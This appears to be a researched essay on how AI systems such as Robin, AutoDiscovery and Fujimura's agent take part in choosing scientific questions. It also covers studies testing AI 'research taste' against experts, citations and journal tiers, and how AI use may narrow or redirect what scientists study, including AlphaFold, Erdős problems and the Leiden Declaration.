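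The researchers tested the top five candidates. Robin had recommended measuring how well the cells cleared away fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available. Robin analysed the results, suggested a follow-up experiment and proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. Ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma, performed best. It increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold in Robin's analysis but 1.75-fold in a human analysis. The drug looked effective in both, but anyone deciding whether it deserved a clinical trial would want to know which figure was right.

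Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues wrote in their post announcing the discovery, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025), that people carried out the experiments but "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". The abstract of the *Nature* version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), makes the narrower claim that Robin fully automates hypothesis generation and data analysis.

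With FutureHouse's AI system, Robin, people chose the disease, decided how many drugs to test, replaced one of the materials, and told Robin what kind of analysis to run. They also decide when to stop, since the research cycle continues until someone is satisfied with a drug. FutureHouse and Google both say that a scientist would always be involved, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a Nature Asia press release about their systems.

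Robin's developers also largely decided what kind of question its users can investigate, because they built it to look for drugs that improve something measurable in cells. Users choose the area, but someone who entered "dementia" would get a list of drugs to test, even if patients and carers cared more about sleep or better home help.

### AutoDiscovery looks for surprises

AutoDiscovery, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, starts with a dataset and no research question. Its developers set it to choose what to explore by Bayesian surprise, which here is how much new evidence changes a language model's beliefs.

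In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) asked a model several times whether a hypothesis was true, first with no evidence and again after the system had analysed the data. Suppose the model answers yes eight times out of ten beforehand. The method adds one yes and one no, so that a few answers can't produce complete certainty, which gives 9 out of 12, or 75%. If the model answers yes only once out of ten after the analysis, those answers are added to the earlier ones and the total becomes 10 out of 22, or 45%. The system counts this as a surprise because confidence has fallen from above 50% to below it. With three yes answers after the analysis, the total would have been 12 out of 22, or 55%, and the system would not have counted a surprise.

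The system then concentrates on lines of inquiry that have already produced surprises, while still trying some it has neglected. The researchers ran it on 21 datasets, with a limit of 500 hypotheses for each, and it found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods.

People with master's degrees or doctorates in scientific and technical subjects then judged a sample of the findings, and 67% of those that AutoDiscovery had identified as surprising also surprised them. When the researchers had the system look for hypotheses that the model rated as useful, only 21% of the findings surprised people. But the search criterion made little difference to how interesting or useful people found the results. Average scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.76 for interest and from 0.78 to 0.80 for usefulness.

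Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too vague to guide an automated search. That may be true, but the scores also suggest that searching for surprising results turns up more of them without turning up more that are worth knowing. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) similarly reports that when cancer researchers used AutoDiscovery, it produced hypotheses that were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense, and that it became much more useful once the researchers contributed their own knowledge.

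People also choose the data, which limits the questions AutoDiscovery can investigate. One of the 21 datasets described people who had donated their brains for Alzheimer's research, including their age, mental abilities and the damage to their brains. The system could look for any pattern among those facts. It could not study what would make life easier for a husband caring for his wife, because the data included nothing about caregivers.

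### When AI writes the question

Alex Davies, who leads work on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, can imagine machines making discoveries while mathematicians try to understand those discoveries and decide which questions to pursue next. Ko Fujimura, of Otsuma Women's University in Japan, tried letting AI choose the question too.

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, separates three decisions that people usually make even when AI does the rest:

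- *Where to look.* Someone sets the research area.
- *What to ask.* Someone writes possible questions and selects one.
- *What to show.* Someone selects which results the public will see.

People also decide which of the system's results to make public, a choice that is easy to overlook. The AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers, became well known when one of its papers scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. Team members had read many of its papers to select the ones they submitted, according to the list of contributions in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026). When OpenAI announced solutions to ten mathematical problems in August 2026, it put the cost at under $2,000 each but did not disclose how many other problems it had tried without success, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics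 and theoretical computer science*. A reader who sees only the successes can't tell how often the AI chooses or answers a question badly.

Fujimura decided only where an AI agent should look, and did so in a sentence or two. The agent wrote the questions, chose one, did the study on a laptop and wrote the paper. Fujimura then reported every run of the finished system.

### Thirteen trial runs

Before the reported runs, Fujimura developed the system over 13 trial runs, revising the instructions after each one. The topics changed a great deal with the wording. The table shows five of the runs.

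| Run | What the instructions said about the area | Questions the agent considered | Study it chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Both were about mathematics | The chance of shared birthdays when some dates are commoner than others |
| 4 | Computer science, with "AI-era problems" welcome | 9 of 16 were about AI or tools for AI agents | Unnoticed errors by the editing tools that AI coding agents use |
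| 6 | Computer science, for readers who are future AI research agents | 16 of 19 were about AI behaviour or research practice | Whether AI agents check results less carefully when the results support their hypothesis |
| 9 | Computer science, for researchers and practitioners in the field | 11 of 15 were about computer systems | How to rank documents in a search |
| 11 | No field, but a hint to use open data on society's problems | 14 of 15 were about society's problems | How to monitor PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, in drinking water |

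In run 10 the agent seems to have taken its topics from its own working conditions. Seven of its 15 questions were about compressing, storing or caching data, or removing duplicates, and the instructions had imposed limits of that kind on the run. Nobody had suggested these limits as a topic, and for run 11 Fujimura told the agent not to take topics from them.

The clearest comparison is between runs 9, 10 and 11, which used the same model in the same environment. The instructions about the area barely changed between runs 9 and 10. Seven of the questions in run 10 closely matched questions from run 9, although the agent couldn't see the earlier run. For run 11, Fujimura removed the field from the instructions and added the sentence about society's problems, and none of the questions matched any from runs 9 or 10.

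These observations had no controls. Fujimura changed other parts of the instructions at the same time, including the intended readers, and the model changed between some runs. Nobody tried removing "computer science" without adding the hint about society. To show what one sentence does, a researcher would have to change only that sentence and run each version many times.

The choice of model probably mattered too. Run 13 used Claude Opus 5.5, and 14 of its 15 questions concerned Japanese institutions or data. The instructions were in Japanese, but the runs that used an OpenAI model with similar instructions produced no such questions.

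### Five runs without human advice

Fujimura then fixed the instructions, which now asked for new technology applied to a problem in society, and reported five runs. Fujimura decided to count one of them, a pilot, only after seeing the results of three later runs. In all five, the agent produced a complete paper without advice from people. It took 33 to 72 minutes to choose each question.

The agent considered 77 questions, all about society or the environment. Seventeen were on environmental topics, 14 on disasters and water, 12 on food and farming, and only seven on health. Four of the five studies it chose used a new kind of numerical summary of satellite images, and the last two both used the same American inventory of wetlands. Fujimura attributes this partly to the requirement for recent technology with public data for checking the answers. Important problems without such data were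 unlikely to be chosen.

The agent scored its own candidate questions for impact, novelty and other qualities, and a second AI model critiqued the top five. The critiques led the agent to change its methods every time but never its choice of question. Two other AI models then reviewed the finished papers. Their reviews mostly rated the papers good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop, but gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nineteen of the 20 reviews described the answer as partly predictable from the way the agent had designed the study. No human evaluation of the papers has been published yet, and five runs with one research model can't show how often such an agent would find an important question.

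### How much can one sentence decide?

The first of the five levels of agenda-setting is dividing money among fields. None of these systems does this, though that may change. Google DeepMind asks how national funding should work if agents propose the best hypotheses for a whole field and the experiments to test them are very expensive. The table compares the other four levels.

| System | Area | Question | Hypothesis to test first | Which results matter |
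|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | People | People | AI ranks them, and people choose from the list | People |
| Robin | People name a disease | The developers set its general form, and AI fills in the details | AI ranks them, and people test the top few | AI interprets the data, and people decide whether to continue |
| AutoDiscovery | People choose the data | AI | AI | AI counts surprises, and people judge whether they make sense |
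| Fujimura's system | People set a broad area, and AI chooses a topic within it | AI | AI | AI decides what to emphasise, and people publish every paper |

People still choose the research area in every system, but only Co-Scientist's users have to state the question. People can also play a small part in choosing hypotheses. Peltz tested his own candidates alongside the AI's, whereas Robin's users mostly worked down its list. Such approval would probably mean little if people had hundreds of lists to read.

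Fujimura argues that leaving the question to AI makes the human choice of area "small, explicit and testable". The choice was small, as a sentence of about 30 words in run 11 appears to have moved the research from computer storage to drinking water. But some of the influences on the agent were not explicit. Fujimura described the intended readers and limited the agent's resources for practical reasons, and both seem to have affected the topics. The finished system also had thousands of words of instructions about what made a good question, and an AI agent's assessments of earlier runs had helped to shape them.

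A sentence like this gives people real control over the research area only if they know how it will affect the agent's choice. They could find out by trying several versions of the sentence and comparing the questions the agent chooses before it starts any research. Since the agent needed about an hour to choose a question, this would take little time compared with the study that followed.

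## Can AI judge better than people which research is worth doing?

Comparing an AI agent's questions is useful only if people can tell which ones are better. Scientists call this skill research taste, the ability to predict which questions and approaches will prove worthwhile. Several teams have tested whether AI has it. Nobody has a list of correct answers, so each team used a substitute, such as experts' opinions, citations, or what scientists went on to do.

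### Agreement with experts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models prefer the same research proposals as experienced researchers do. The project came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals about AI safety, and four researchers from a group of ten scored each one from 1 to 5. They scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

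Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. In 17% of disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. More evidence could settle a disagreement about whether a technique works, but not necessarily one about how much novelty matters.

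The team kept the 92 clearest pairs, in which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Researchers from outside that discussion favoured the same proposal about 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and almost all the other models' scores were consistent with guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5's true rate may be close to chance or not far below the researchers' rate.

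Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. The models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. Its score also rose with more time to reason, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest.

Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, tried to predict which of SciMuse's ideas the Max Planck research leaders would find interesting. Given one idea the leaders had rated four or five and one they had rated lower, OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked them correctly about 67% of the time. A small program that used only data on how the ideas' concepts appear in the scientific literature, not the text of the ideas, was right 63% of the time. The leaders had rated about half of that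 program's top five suggestions highly, compared with a quarter of all the ideas. But Gu and Krenn point out that an interesting idea may be neither important nor feasible.

Experts also differ too much for one AI to match them all. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare pairs of proposed research directions, and some had opposite preferences about the same pair. One researcher may favour a new concept where another wants something widely useful.

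### Citations and journals

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained language models to tell from titles and abstracts which of two papers had more citations. They used 720,341 pairs, each made up of papers from the same field and period.

The models learned by trial and error. For each pair, a model wrote several answers, each with its reasoning and a choice. A correct choice earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. The training then strengthened the answers that did better than the group's average:

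*advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards*

If a model answers eight times and is right twice, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to reason as it did when it was right. If all eight answers are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that pair.

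The best trained model was right on 82.7% of the test pairs. It had to choose the correct paper in both orders, so random guessing would have scored 25%. It did equally well on papers from 2025, which came out after its training data ended. But GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general model without this training, scored 81.6%. Tong and colleagues compared their model with other models, not scientists, so the result doesn't show that AI predicts citations better than people do.

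They then used a trained judge to teach another model to propose ideas. That model wrote several ideas at a time, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. The larger version's ideas after training beat its ideas from before training 81.5% of the time. However, three other language models picked the winners, and nobody has tried the ideas.

Predicting citations is also different from judging which research is worth doing. An abstract usually reports what the researchers found, so the judge was mostly assessing finished work. Novel papers gather citations slowly, and a useful paper on a neglected disease may never get many because few people work on the disease. Gu and Krenn found weak evidence that scientists are less interested in ideas built from concepts with high predicted citations. Scientists rated these ideas 2.35 out of 5 on average,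 compared with 2.45 for ideas built from random concepts.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used journals' decisions instead. They reduced published articles to short pitches that gave the question and the theory but no methods or results. The task was to identify from the pitch which of four tiers of journal had published the article. They trained small language models on thousands of earlier examples from eight social sciences.

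In a test on management research pitches, 48 journal editors and editorial board members were right 36.2% of the time on average. Their majority vote, where there was one, was right 41.6% of the time. The best trained model was right on 59.2% of the 120 pitches, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

This is the clearest case of AI beating experts, but the AI was predicting a journal's tier. Every pitch came from a published article, so the test leaves out ideas that journals rejected or that nobody pursued. A model could do well by learning which topics and theories leading journals tend to publish. An editor who thought a leading journal had published a weak idea would be marked wrong for saying so.

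The general models in the same study averaged only 31.1%, partly because they were too generous. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier. Although they couldn't tell where editors set the cutoffs between tiers, they could often tell which of two pitches had reached the better journal. GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time, not far behind a specially trained model's 84.3%.

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that AI was also too generous when judging research methods. They took 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and used the reviewers' scores to label each design strong or weak. On average, twelve models approved 74% of the weak designs. When told to reject anything not clearly strong, the models approved only 20% of the weak designs, but the share of strong designs they recognised fell from 92% to 36%, and GPT-5.4 rejected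 every strong design. A funder that relied on such a model could therefore change much of what it supported by rewording the instructions.

### What scientists did next

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. The team then measured how closely the proposals resembled the papers that scientists in those areas published in 2026.

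One measure compares the earlier work that a proposal and a paper cite, by dividing the number of sources they share by the number that appear in either. If each cites 20 sources and they share five, the overlap is 5 ÷ 35, or 14%. The other measure compares ideas on five features, including the problem, the approach and the research plan. Rare matches count for more:

*weight = −log₂(share of human papers that match another on this feature)*

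A feature has a weight of 1 if half the papers match another paper on it, and a weight of 4 if only a sixteenth do.

Even human papers don't match one another closely, so Zhong and colleagues compared the AI proposals' similarity to the human papers with the human papers' similarity to each other. The AI proposals reached about 26% of the human level for citations and 18% for ideas. They matched the human papers far more often on the problem than on the approach. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the AI, because scientists writing in mid-2026 could respond to months of work that the agents couldn't search.

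Scoring AI this way also penalises good ideas that the field missed. An AI that had recommended following up Mendel's peas in 1870 would have scored badly, because hardly anyone did. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) objects that such scoring rewards an AI for recovering the one path that research happened to take. It has models state what result would prove each proposal wrong, and compares the quality of the proposed tests. *Priced Guidance* (2026) credits an idea that differs from the published one if it pursues the same direction and makes as much sense. Both methods still need a person or another AI to judge what makes sense.

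Zhong and colleagues checked whether their AI agents had found good ideas that scientists overlooked. Eleven reviewers scored 192 documents, half AI proposals and half human papers, without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale for expected success, AI proposals that matched human papers scored 15 points below those papers. Unmatched proposals scored 26 points below unmatched human papers. So the unmatched proposals seem to have been weaker ideas on average, rather than overlooked opportunities.

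Other results from the same review suggest that matching is a poor measure of quality. The gap in overall rating was 11 points whether or not the proposals had a match. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few, yet its proposals were rated almost as high overall as the human papers, and higher on the value of their contribution. The reviewers suspected AI in 86% of their reviews of AI proposals, which may have affected their scores. Published papers also had an advantage in expected success, because ideas that fail are less likely to become papers.

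*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) used a smaller version of the same approach. Models saw the goal and results of a machine-learning paper and two possible next steps, one recommended by the paper's authors and one from a similar paper. Eight models chose the authors' step in 45.0% to 67.5% of 80 such pairs, counting only choices that stayed the same when the order of the two steps changed.

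Ten people who tried some of the pairs agreed with the authors in 61.1% of their choices, but they saw each pair in only one order, so their score isn't comparable with the models' scores. Always choosing the step whose wording was closer to the paper's would have scored 80%, better than any of the models. A high score on this test may therefore have little to do with taste. Trehan and Chopra use the test to find out what models prefer, and don't treat the authors' choice as correct. When models consistently disagreed with the authors, they often favoured making a method work at a larger scale or in more settings.

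### What happened when people tried the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, came closest to testing ideas by their results. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each one an idea for improving language models. Experts had written 19 of the ideas and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

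Before anyone did the work, reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10, compared with 4.6 for the human ideas. Afterwards, the AI's ideas scored 3.4 and the human ones 4.0. The final difference could be due to chance, but the AI's ideas clearly fell further, by about 2 points compared with 0.6 for the human ideas.

Reviewers of the untested ideas had often assumed that the method would work. They had also liked ambitious plans that proved impractical. One AI idea impressed them because native speakers of several languages would judge the results, but the researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money. Leaving out the six projects with changes like this did not alter the conclusion.

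The study gives as much reason to doubt human judgement as to doubt AI's ideas, though it is usually read as a warning about the ideas. Experts preferred a set of ideas that turned out to be no better, and in most cases their early scores were only weakly related to the scores given after the ideas had been tried. The AI ideas that had excited reviewers most even tended to be less exciting once somebody had tried them. If a test had used the early scores as the right answers, an AI that correctly predicted which ideas would disappoint would have scored worse for it.

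The study covered only research on new ways of instructing language models, and the AI generated ideas but did not judge them. The final scores also came from reviewers reading a short paper, so they don't show whether anyone found the work useful later.

### Why the results seem to conflict

The scores are hard to compare because guessing gives different results on different tests.

| Test | What counted as right | Guessing | People | Best AI |
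|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | A confident researcher's preference | 50% | 77% | 60% |
| Gu and Krenn | A research leader's interest | 50% | No figure | 67% |
| Tong and colleagues | The paper with more citations | 25% | No figure | 82.7% |
| Gong and colleagues | The journal's tier, in management | 25% | 41.6% | 59.2% |
| Trehan and Chopra | The authors' next step | 25% for AI, 50% for people | 61.1% | 67.5% |

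AI was better than experts at predicting journal tiers but worse at predicting researchers' preferences. These results are compatible because the model that beat the experts was trained on 4,479 examples of what management journals publish, while the models that Baig and colleagues tested had no such training. Journals also leave a long record of fairly consistent decisions, which is easier to learn from than the opinions of ten people who often disagree.

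None of the tests based on agreement with experts could show that AI judges research better than people collectively do. Suppose an AI agrees with experts on 80 of 100 pairs and disagrees on 20. It scores 80% whether the experts or the AI were right about those 20. An AI can beat an individual scientist at predicting what the profession will favour, which would be useful to a journal or a PhD student, but such an AI would share the profession's blind spots.

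Many of the models are also out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and Trehan and Chopra tested models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro. Two of the six models in *IdeaTaste* are also from 2025. The other four are from 2026 but don't include the strongest models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Baig and colleagues tested the leading models of August 2026, but those companies have since released newer ones. Low scores for older models are weak evidence about what AI can do now, and even weaker evidence about what it will be able to do next year.

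### What would show that AI judges better?

A fair test would have scientists and AI choose questions in advance, give each question the same budget, and judge the choices by their results. It could work like this:

1. Scientists and an AI separately choose projects from the same large pool. A third set comes from a lottery.
2. Before work begins, scientists and the people the research is meant to help agree on what would count as a valuable result.
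3. Research teams carry out the projects on equal budgets, without knowing who chose them.
4. Judges who don't know either score the results, and score them again some years later.

The lottery would show whether the AI or the people chose better than chance. Equal budgets would keep predictions from becoming self-fulfilling. Khosrowi asks whether systems that predict discoveries also influence which ones scientists make. If everyone works on the questions an AI recommends, those questions will probably lead to more citations, even if others would have been just as fruitful.

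The test would have to be large. Suppose 40% of the AI's projects would succeed, compared with 30% of the scientists'. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the usual statistical test, the organisers would need about 350 projects on each side. If each project took about 100 hours, as in Si and colleagues' study, the total would be about 70,000 hours. Projects chosen by both sides wouldn't help determine who chose better, so the pool would have to be large enough for the AI and the scientists to disagree often.

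AI research systems could make such a test affordable in computing and mathematics, where they can do much of the work. It would be far harder in medicine, where 700 clinical trials would take years and cost billions. The organisers should also compare each set of choices as a whole, because scientists who chose a wider range of projects might do better overall than an AI that chose better individual projects.

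### Will AI's judgement overtake ours?

The best reason to think AI can judge this better than people is that it can practise far more. A scientist may choose a few dozen major problems in a lifetime and wait years to learn how each choice turned out. An AI that can run an experiment in an hour could see the results of thousands of choices in a month. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes a step in this direction by training small models on public leaderboards to predict which of two ideas will perform better before anyone tests them.

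What AI learns about judging research in one field can also carry over to another. When Tong and colleagues trained a model only on computer science papers, its accuracy on physics papers rose from 64% to 71%. AI may also learn when to trust its own judgement. Gong and colleagues' models were right about 95% of the time on average in the tenth of predictions they were most confident about, while the management experts' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. And the human standard is not very high, given how little researchers agreed before discussion and how poorly reviewers predicted results.

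The best reason for doubt is that practice helps only if the feedback measures the right thing. Quick feedback exists for benchmark scores and proofs a computer can check, but not for whether a discovery will matter in 20 years or make life easier for people with dementia. An AI trained on quick feedback may become excellent at choosing research that produces quick results. Training on past decisions doesn't solve this, because nobody knows how the rejected projects would have turned out. Past decisions also go out of date. When Gong and colleagues trained a model on articles from 2015 to 2020, it scored 46.7% on recent articles, while the same model trained on newer articles scored 58.3%.

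There is also no agreed measure of research value. If two researchers disagree because one cares more about novelty and the other about usefulness, an AI can't be more accurate than both of them until someone decides how much novelty and usefulness should count.

AI will therefore probably overtake people first at estimating a project's chance of success, in fields where trials are quick and cheap. Showing that AI is also better at estimating how valuable the answer would be may take much longer. People aren't necessarily good at this either, since scientists also learn slowly when results take decades and have no agreed measure of value. In fields where results take that long, neither people nor AI can yet prove that they choose better.

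## Does using AI change which questions get studied?

AI can change what scientists study even if it is bad at judging research. If it makes some questions much easier to answer than others, scientists may move towards those questions without anyone deciding that they matter more.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this question so far. It covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to identify the papers that used AI, and it found 310,957, or 0.75%.

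Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers than those who didn't, received 4.84 times more citations, and led their first research project 1.37 years earlier. But the papers that used AI, taken together, covered a narrower range of subjects than the papers that didn't.

### Measuring how much ground science covers

To compare subjects, Hao and colleagues used a program that turns a paper's title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then took samples of papers and calculated what they call knowledge extent:

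*knowledge extent = distance from the centre of the sample to its farthest paper*

Suppose three papers lie along a line at 0, 2 and 10. Their centre is at 4 and the farthest paper is 6 away, so the knowledge extent is 6. If the third paper were at 7 instead, the centre would be at 3 and the knowledge extent would be 4.

The median range of topics was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. A single unusual paper can change this measure a lot, but AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, which tracks how evenly papers are spread across subjects.

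According to the study's summary, AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied". This claim goes further than the evidence, which compares papers that use AI with papers that don't, rather than science before and after AI. Even if papers that use AI cluster around a few subjects, science as a whole narrows only if scientists abandon other subjects to use AI.

The study can't show that using AI changes which questions get studied. Scientists whose subjects already had plenty of data may simply have been the first to find AI useful. Productive scientists may also be quicker to adopt AI, although AI users still had more papers and citations when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers. The researchers accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

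Most of the AI in the study is also old. The most common methods were programs that classify data or recognise images, and these programs don't suggest research questions. Papers published since 2023 show a similar pattern, but Hao and colleagues call that result preliminary.

### Following the data

How much scientists used AI in a subject was almost unrelated to the subject's popularity, earlier impact or priority for funders. The amount of available data mattered far more. Hao and colleagues worry that scientists will neglect questions for which data are necessarily scarce, such as how natural phenomena began. *The Thrill of Surprise*, a University of Chicago page about the project, calls for AI that helps scientists observe new things as well as analyse existing data.

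Career incentives may also affect which questions researchers choose. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) warns that scholars could start choosing topics mainly for the chance to use AI, because they expect such work to get noticed.

AlphaFold offers a better test of cause and effect because biologists suddenly gained access to its predictions in 2021, and those predictions were much better for some proteins than for others. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, used those differences to study 530,495 proteins. For a protein that AlphaFold2 predicted well throughout, the number of experimentally determined structures added to the public archive rose by 41%. Additions for proteins already in the archive rose by 64%.

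Scientists did not determine more first structures of new proteins, and those they did determine tended to be of proteins similar to known ones. They were using the predictions to ask more detailed questions, such as how a protein changes shape or binds to a drug. Those questions are valuable, but future AI systems will learn from these experiments. Data on an unfamiliar protein would improve those systems, but the laboratory that produces it gets little of that benefit.

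Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that AlphaFold broadened research that builds on protein structures. Basic research on proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins that had one. This is compatible with Mohnen and Gans' result. A biologist who can get a good predicted structure for free doesn't need to spend months determining one and can go straight to studying what the protein does. Hill and Stein found no sign yet that early drug development had also moved to these proteins.

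*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) is harder to reconcile with Mohnen and Gans's findings, because it uses the same archive. It found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2's release, mainly among studies that cited AlphaFold2. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because a decline can stop without first structures becoming more common, but they point in different directions.

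More capable AI might have a different effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models by Gans in which moderately capable AI makes familiar work easier, so scientists do more of it. They turn to more novel questions only when AI is good enough at connecting distant pieces of knowledge. If these models are right, studies of older AI may be a poor guide to how more capable AI will affect which questions scientists choose.

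### When everyone asks similar models

Scientists who ask AI what to study may also get much the same answer. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports that leading models from four companies tend to make the same mistakes in chemistry and physics. The correlation between any two models' errors was above 0.8, where 1 would mean they always erred together. This is probably because companies train their models on much of the same text.

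Suppose ten laboratories each pick one of ten equally promising approaches at random. On average, they will try between six and seven different ones. Now suppose each laboratory follows an AI's recommendation, and each AI has an 80% chance of recommending the same favourite and otherwise picks at random from the other nine. The laboratories will then try only about three approaches, even if they use different companies' models.

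There are signs that models might suggest the same research, such as the closely matching questions in two of Fujimura's trial runs, but shared mistakes on questions with known answers don't prove that they will. Human scientists also often choose the same topics, so AI's effect should be judged against how much they would have done so without it.

### Predictions that come true because people follow them

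Some AI systems predict which topics scientists will study next. Khosrowi points out that such a prediction can cause what it predicts, just as a forecast that a bank will run short of cash can cause the shortage by leading customers to withdraw their money.

AI systems that predict research directions are hard to evaluate because their predictions can change what scientists study. Suppose an AI lists 100 pairs of topics that it expects scientists to connect, and they would have connected 20 of them anyway. If a funder offers grants for the listed pairs, scientists might connect 60. The AI's accuracy would triple, but only because people acted on its predictions. Accuracy is evidence that the AI understands how a field develops if nobody has seen its predictions, but once people have seen them, it may only reflect the AI's influence.

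An AI's predictions could also drive scientists away from a topic, since some will avoid a predicted topic to escape the competition. Khosrowi suggests that steering might do good by speeding up worthwhile work, leading people to good ideas they would have missed, and putting them off bad ones. It could also lead them to bad ideas or away from good ones. To find out which happens, a funder could publish a random half of an AI's recommendations, keep the other half secret, and later compare what scientists had achieved on each half.

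Khosrowi describes a system that Sourati and Evans (2023) built to look for ideas in materials science and medicine that people are likely to miss. It records which materials and properties appear together in published research, which scientists have worked on each, and with whom. Someone who has studied a material is more likely to discover that it has a certain electrical property if a past collaborator is an expert on that property. The system can therefore predict discoveries that people are well placed to make. It can also search for plausible discoveries that nobody is well placed to make, which Sourati and Evans call "alien" hypotheses. They report that these hypotheses outperformed published discoveries.

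AI doesn't have to make research more uniform, because developers can reward it for finding neglected ideas instead of popular ones. Khosrowi adds that an idea isn't worth pursuing just because people would otherwise miss it, so somebody still has to judge whether it is good.

### Why Erdős's problems fell early

In mathematics, AI has already answered many questions that people had posed. Some of the first came from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He posed thousands of problems in papers and letters and offered cash prizes for some, from $10 to several thousand dollars, depending on how important or difficult he thought they were. In 2023, Thomas Bloom, a British mathematician, began collecting the problems on a website.

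Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* explains why AI companies and amateurs started there:

- Most of the problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which language models find easier than other areas.
- They vary widely in difficulty, so even a model of uneven ability could solve some.
- Bloom had put them in one place and worked out what the unclear ones meant, so companies could use the list as a test.

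In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team reported that its AI had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Thomas Bloom's Erdős problems website listed several hundred open problems, but the team tried only those that somebody had already written in formal logic, a requirement that has nothing to do with a problem's importance.

Low costs also helped people outside professional research pursue neglected questions. In January, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left college without a degree, used a publicly available model to solve one of the more obscure problems. A question like that can be worth an evening and some computing even if it isn't worth months of a professor's time.

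Some of the problems AI solved were important. Later in May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be the same distance apart. Tim Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize, wrote that he would have recommended such a paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". Bloom and three colleagues then used related techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture, so the AI's result also gave people new problems to work on.

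AI has also changed what mathematicians choose to do. Noga Alon of Princeton University has solved a few dozen Erdős problems but has stopped trying to solve more. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he told Quanta Magazine. But Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company, does more mathematics than before, partly because AI helps him and partly because people he met through Bloom's site invite him to work with them.

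### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) warns that, as technology companies become more involved, questions may get priority for their "amenability to automated mathematics" rather than for the deeper significance experts see in them. A group of mathematicians and other scholars published the declaration on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

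The Declaration explains why companies might have different priorities from mathematicians. A computer can check a formal proof without human help, so a company can generate vast numbers of problems, have its AI attempt them, and use the results to train better models. Solving a famous problem is also good advertising. Neither purpose requires the answer to matter much to mathematics. If universities hire and fund people for using AI, mathematicians would also have a reason to choose problems that suit it. The signatories want governments to pay for public computing, and they want research laboratories that study automated mathematics independently of industry.

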